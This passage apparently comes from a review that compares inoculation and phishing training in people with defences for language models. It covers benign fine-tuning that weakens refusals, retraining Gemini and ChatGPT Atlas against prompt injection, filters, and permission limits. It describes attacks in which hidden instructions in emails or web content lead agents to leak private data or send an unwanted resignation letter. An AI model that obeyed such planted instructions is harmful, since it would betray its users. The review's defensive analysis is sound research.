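| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text and the game had large effects at first, but about half or more of those effects disappeared within ten days. The video's effect was smaller but lasted better, although the paper is inconsistent about how long. According to the abstract, videos can remain effective for a month, but according to the discussion, their effect lost significance within two weeks.

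Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main factor in how long inoculation lasts. People who remembered more of the inoculation resisted misinformation better, and the effects faded along a curve like the forgetting curves in memory research. Boosters generally improved memory without making people more motivated to resist.

This is good evidence that memory predicts how long protection lasts, but weaker evidence that restoring memory restores protection. In the text experiment, people who had the booster remembered the message 0.74 standard deviations better than those who had read it once, but their resistance was only 0.19 standard deviations higher, which could be due to chance. Bad News players also remembered more after a booster, but it had no clear effect on their ratings. The researchers tried three booster videos, and a reminder of how to spot emotional manipulation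 worked best. A video that only warned of the threat had no clear effect on memory, yet it did about as well as a repeat of the original video.

### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. They are the closest human counterpart to prompt injection, because attackers keep changing them and people encounter them during other work. Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page that explains the mistake. This gives people realistic practice and immediate feedback, much like the game "Missing".

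Workplace results have been disappointing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. The trial used ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. Four groups saw some form of training page when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

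The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Avoiding one email also didn't reliably predict resistance to later ones. About 10% of staff had clicked on a link by the end of the first month, and 56% by the end of the eighth.

One reason for the small effect is that staff spent little time on the training. They ended more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. People who had completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail later than people who had seen one without finishing it. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because people who completed an ordinary page of advice showed no such benefit. But finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so the people who did it may already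 have been unusually careful.

An earlier trial found that embedded training did harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page after a dangerous action, such as entering a password. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

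Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns involving 19,341 employees at a US university. Employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasion, and it largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email. But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click.

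*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025) is much more positive. Tóth reports that continuous training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months in 20 organisations with more than 1,300 employees. But a fall over time is hard to interpret unless an untrained group receives the same emails. As Ho and colleagues point out, switching from convincing emails to weak ones can easily outweigh any effect of training.

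The small effects in employees are less relevant to models, because a model can't close the training page after ten seconds.

### How later fine-tuning weakens safety training

A model's training doesn't fade with time as a person's does, but companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can undo part of its safety training even when the data are harmless.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open chat models on five ordinary data sets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The data sets of everyday instructions and answers raised compliance the most. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After brief training on 1,600 examples from one of these sets,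 it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the set and on chance differences between training runs.

Mathematics problems and medical questions mostly did little harm in these experiments, but mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the same collection of problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict. Even with identical settings, repeated runs on the same data sometimes differed by as much as 26 points, so one safe result doesn't show that the next run will be safe.

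Cao and colleagues then tested whether the models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. For each original model they built a probe, a simple formula that separates the two kinds of request using the model's internal activity. They applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions and used *d′* to measure how well its scores separated the two kinds. Measured at the end of the request, *d′* was between 97% and 113% of its original value in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

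The difference appeared just before the model began its answer, when versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other versions. The weakened versions could still represent a request as harmful, but that representation had less influence on what they did next. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals.

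Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for the change in these models, though it plausibly explains why inoculation fades in people. The comparison is limited because a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The harmful requests were also plain, so resistance to jailbreaks or social pressure might weaken sooner, later or for a different reason.

If the models still recognise harm, practice at refusing harmful requests may be more useful than more lessons about which requests are harmful. Another option is to protect refusals during fine-tuning, which *RefusalGuard* does by preserving the internal structure behind them. When models were fine-tuned on mathematics problems, it kept them much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they still performed competitively on the mathematics. Whichever method developers use, they should repeat the full set of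 safety tests, including those with harmless requests, after every fine-tuning run.

### Retraining on newly found attacks

Attackers also change their methods, and defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 defence set-ups in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them about 92% of the time on average.

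Developers respond by searching for new attacks and retraining on them. Google's account of this work, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. In the tests, instructions hidden in outside material tried to make the agent reveal private information. The training for Gemini 2.5 worked as follows:

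1. Create many realistic conversations, with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. Use automated attackers to find hidden instructions that succeed.
3. Collect good responses to the same material by adding a protective warning to the prompt, and keep only those in which the model does the user's task and ignores the attack.
4. Fine-tune the model on these responses, and train it further with reinforcement learning.

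The third step resembles consistency training because the model learns from responses close to its own. It also teaches the model some of the behaviour that the warning produced.

Google first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks that had been effective against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The results were much less favourable when the researchers then ran the automated attackers against the new model. The table shows success rates for attempts to obtain a passport number. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

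| Automated attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, first method | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary language, second method | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Almost all the protection against random-looking text carried over to the calendar, but the most effective attacker still succeeded there 94.6% of the time. The two models also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of this training. Google suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language.

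OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI trains an automated attacker, retrains the agent on the attacks that still work, and releases the new version. In one example, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and instructions. It gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much each round helps. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be completely solved.

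A psychological booster mostly repeats a lesson that people have begun to forget, while retraining a model adds a new lesson because the attacks have changed. Developers still need to keep the old attacks in their tests, since each round of fine-tuning could weaken earlier protection. But a good score on old attacks shows only that the model hasn't got worse at resisting them.

User reports can also reveal new attacks. In Lain and colleagues' trial, employees could report suspicious emails with a button. The researchers estimate that if attackers sent the same email to 100 people in a company of 1,000, someone would probably report it within five minutes. About 68% of the reports were accurate, and an automatic filter handled most of the rest, leaving staff with roughly 1.5 emails a day to check. Users may never see hidden instructions, so developers also need to monitor what their agents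 do.

### Changing the judge or the surroundings

The alternative to training people is to change the task, which psychologists call choice architecture. For example, a form might show an applicant's test results before the name and photograph, so that the reader forms a first impression from the results.

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments, of which 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined the two approaches. Both approaches reduced every category of bias in the review. But no experiment compared the two directly, so the review can't show which works better.

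The evidence for choice architecture comes from more realistic conditions. About 35% of those experiments took place in the field, compared with 16% of the experiments on training, warnings and feedback, and the choice architecture samples were about ten times as large on average. Unlike training, choice architecture requires someone to work out which option is less biased before arranging the choice to favour it.

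Technology can also change the surroundings, for instance through how a screen presents information. Across 100 investigations of such methods, researchers reported 80% as effective, 6% as partly effective and 14% as ineffective. The true success rate is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to publish successes. A simple count also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

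Lain and colleagues' phishing trial comes close to the missing comparison because it tested training and warnings on the same workforce. The group that saw a short warning above each simulated phishing email performed 998 dangerous actions, the group that saw a warning with reasons performed 893, and the group that saw no warning performed 2,994. The warnings therefore prevented about two-thirds of the dangerous actions, while the training page increased them by about a quarter.

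Unlike the general warnings discussed earlier, these appeared on the suspicious message itself, so people didn't have to notice by themselves that a lesson applied. The result somewhat overstates how well such warnings would work in practice, because the experimenters knew which emails were simulated attacks and could mark them all. A real filter would miss some attacks and put warnings on some legitimate messages.

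Other changes don't depend on anyone paying attention. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may gain more from technical measures than from training. A password manager, for instance, can fill in a password only on the correct website, however convincing a phishing email or fake site is, because it checks the site's address.

### Filters and permission limits for models

Developers can surround a model with similar protection. Programs called classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs, and block anything that looks like an attack or a harmful answer. Permission limits restrict what an agent can see or do. An agent without access to a user's tax records can't send them to an attacker, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

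Either safeguard sometimes blocks legitimate work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Safeguard | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
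| Attack detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Limit on available tools | 6.8% | 73.1% | 56.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Remove unnecessary data from the agent's requests | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Remove suspicious instructions from incoming text | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both kinds of removal | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

CaMeL runs an agent inside software that enforces rules about what it may do, and its figures come from earlier published work. The last three safeguards use a second language model to edit the text that passes between the agent and its tools. Editing incoming text worked best here. It let the agent continue with the rest of a document, and it lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by about 9 percentage points, though the margins of error are several points wide. The detector stopped most attacks but halved the number of harmless tasks the agent completed.

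These attacks were fixed in advance, so the 0% doesn't show that an agent would be safe from someone who studied the safeguard. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also argue that such tests are too easy and contain errors. On a second test, Agent Security Bench, the same method of editing incoming text reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%, but also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 72.8% to 64.3%. The researchers attribute the remaining successful attacks to harmless-looking actions that the test counts as failures.

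Google's experiments included a filter that blocks text with improbable wording. The researchers set it to block 1% of harmless material, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a 1% error rate can cause problems for an agent that reads many documents. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages has about a 40% chance of having at least one blocked.

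A classifier can also protect against jailbreaks by checking the model's answer. An attack is useful only if the dangerous content appears in the output, however elaborate the story around the request. But the classifier has to distinguish dangerous detail from legitimate fiction, history or medicine, so it can cause over-refusal even when the model would have answered.

Permission limits replace some of these judgements with rules about actions. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, to give it specific tasks, and to check its requests for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. Keeping the agent logged out works even if an attacker has manipulated it. Confirmation depends on a person, who may stop reading the requests if there are too many.

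### Dividing the work

Developers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model when a rule can identify the harm without judging the reasons behind a request, but they need to rely more on training when the right response depends on those reasons.

The developer of an assistant that reads a user's email and manages a calendar could let it read messages freely but require approval before it writes to anyone the user hasn't named. A second model could remove instructions from incoming mail that have nothing to do with the user's request. Training would then deal with the less obvious cases, such as a message from a real colleague that asks the assistant to move a meeting. The user may want this, so a rule against following any instruction in an email would make the assistant much less useful.

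Training is most needed to prevent sycophancy. If a model changes a correct calculation because a user insists it is wrong, the harm is the new answer itself, so limiting the model's access to tools does nothing to prevent it. To catch the error, a classifier would have to determine the right answer, or at least evaluate the user's reasons, which is the same task the model failed.

Google's results show how training and an outside safeguard can work together. Against the strongest attacker in the calendar test, the trained Gemini 2.5 failed 94.6% of the time without a warning. With a warning not to reveal private information, Gemini 2.0 failed 10.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 failed 6.2%. The warning came at the end of the prompt, after the outside material, and worked much better than a description of prompt injection placed before that material. Google notes that a real product may not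 be able to use such a warning, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with people they trust.

Adding safeguards isn't always worth the cost. Let *p*₁ be the share of tasks that contain an attack and *p*₀ the share that don't. If a safeguard lowers the attack success rate by *a* and the share of harmless tasks completed by *b*, it is worth adding when

$$p_1\,a\,C_1 > p_0\,b\,C_0$$

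where *C*₁ is the harm from a successful attack and *C*₀ the harm from a failed harmless task. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. With the AgentDojo figures, editing incoming text is worthwhile if a successful attack is at least 155 times as bad as a failed task. The detector would need a ratio of about 830.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added a second safeguard, which removed unnecessary data from the agent's requests, attack success stayed at 0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 74.1% to 58.4%. The second safeguard might still help against an attacker who had learned to get past the first, so the developer should measure *a* with adaptive attacks on the whole system, and again whenever the model or a safeguard changes.
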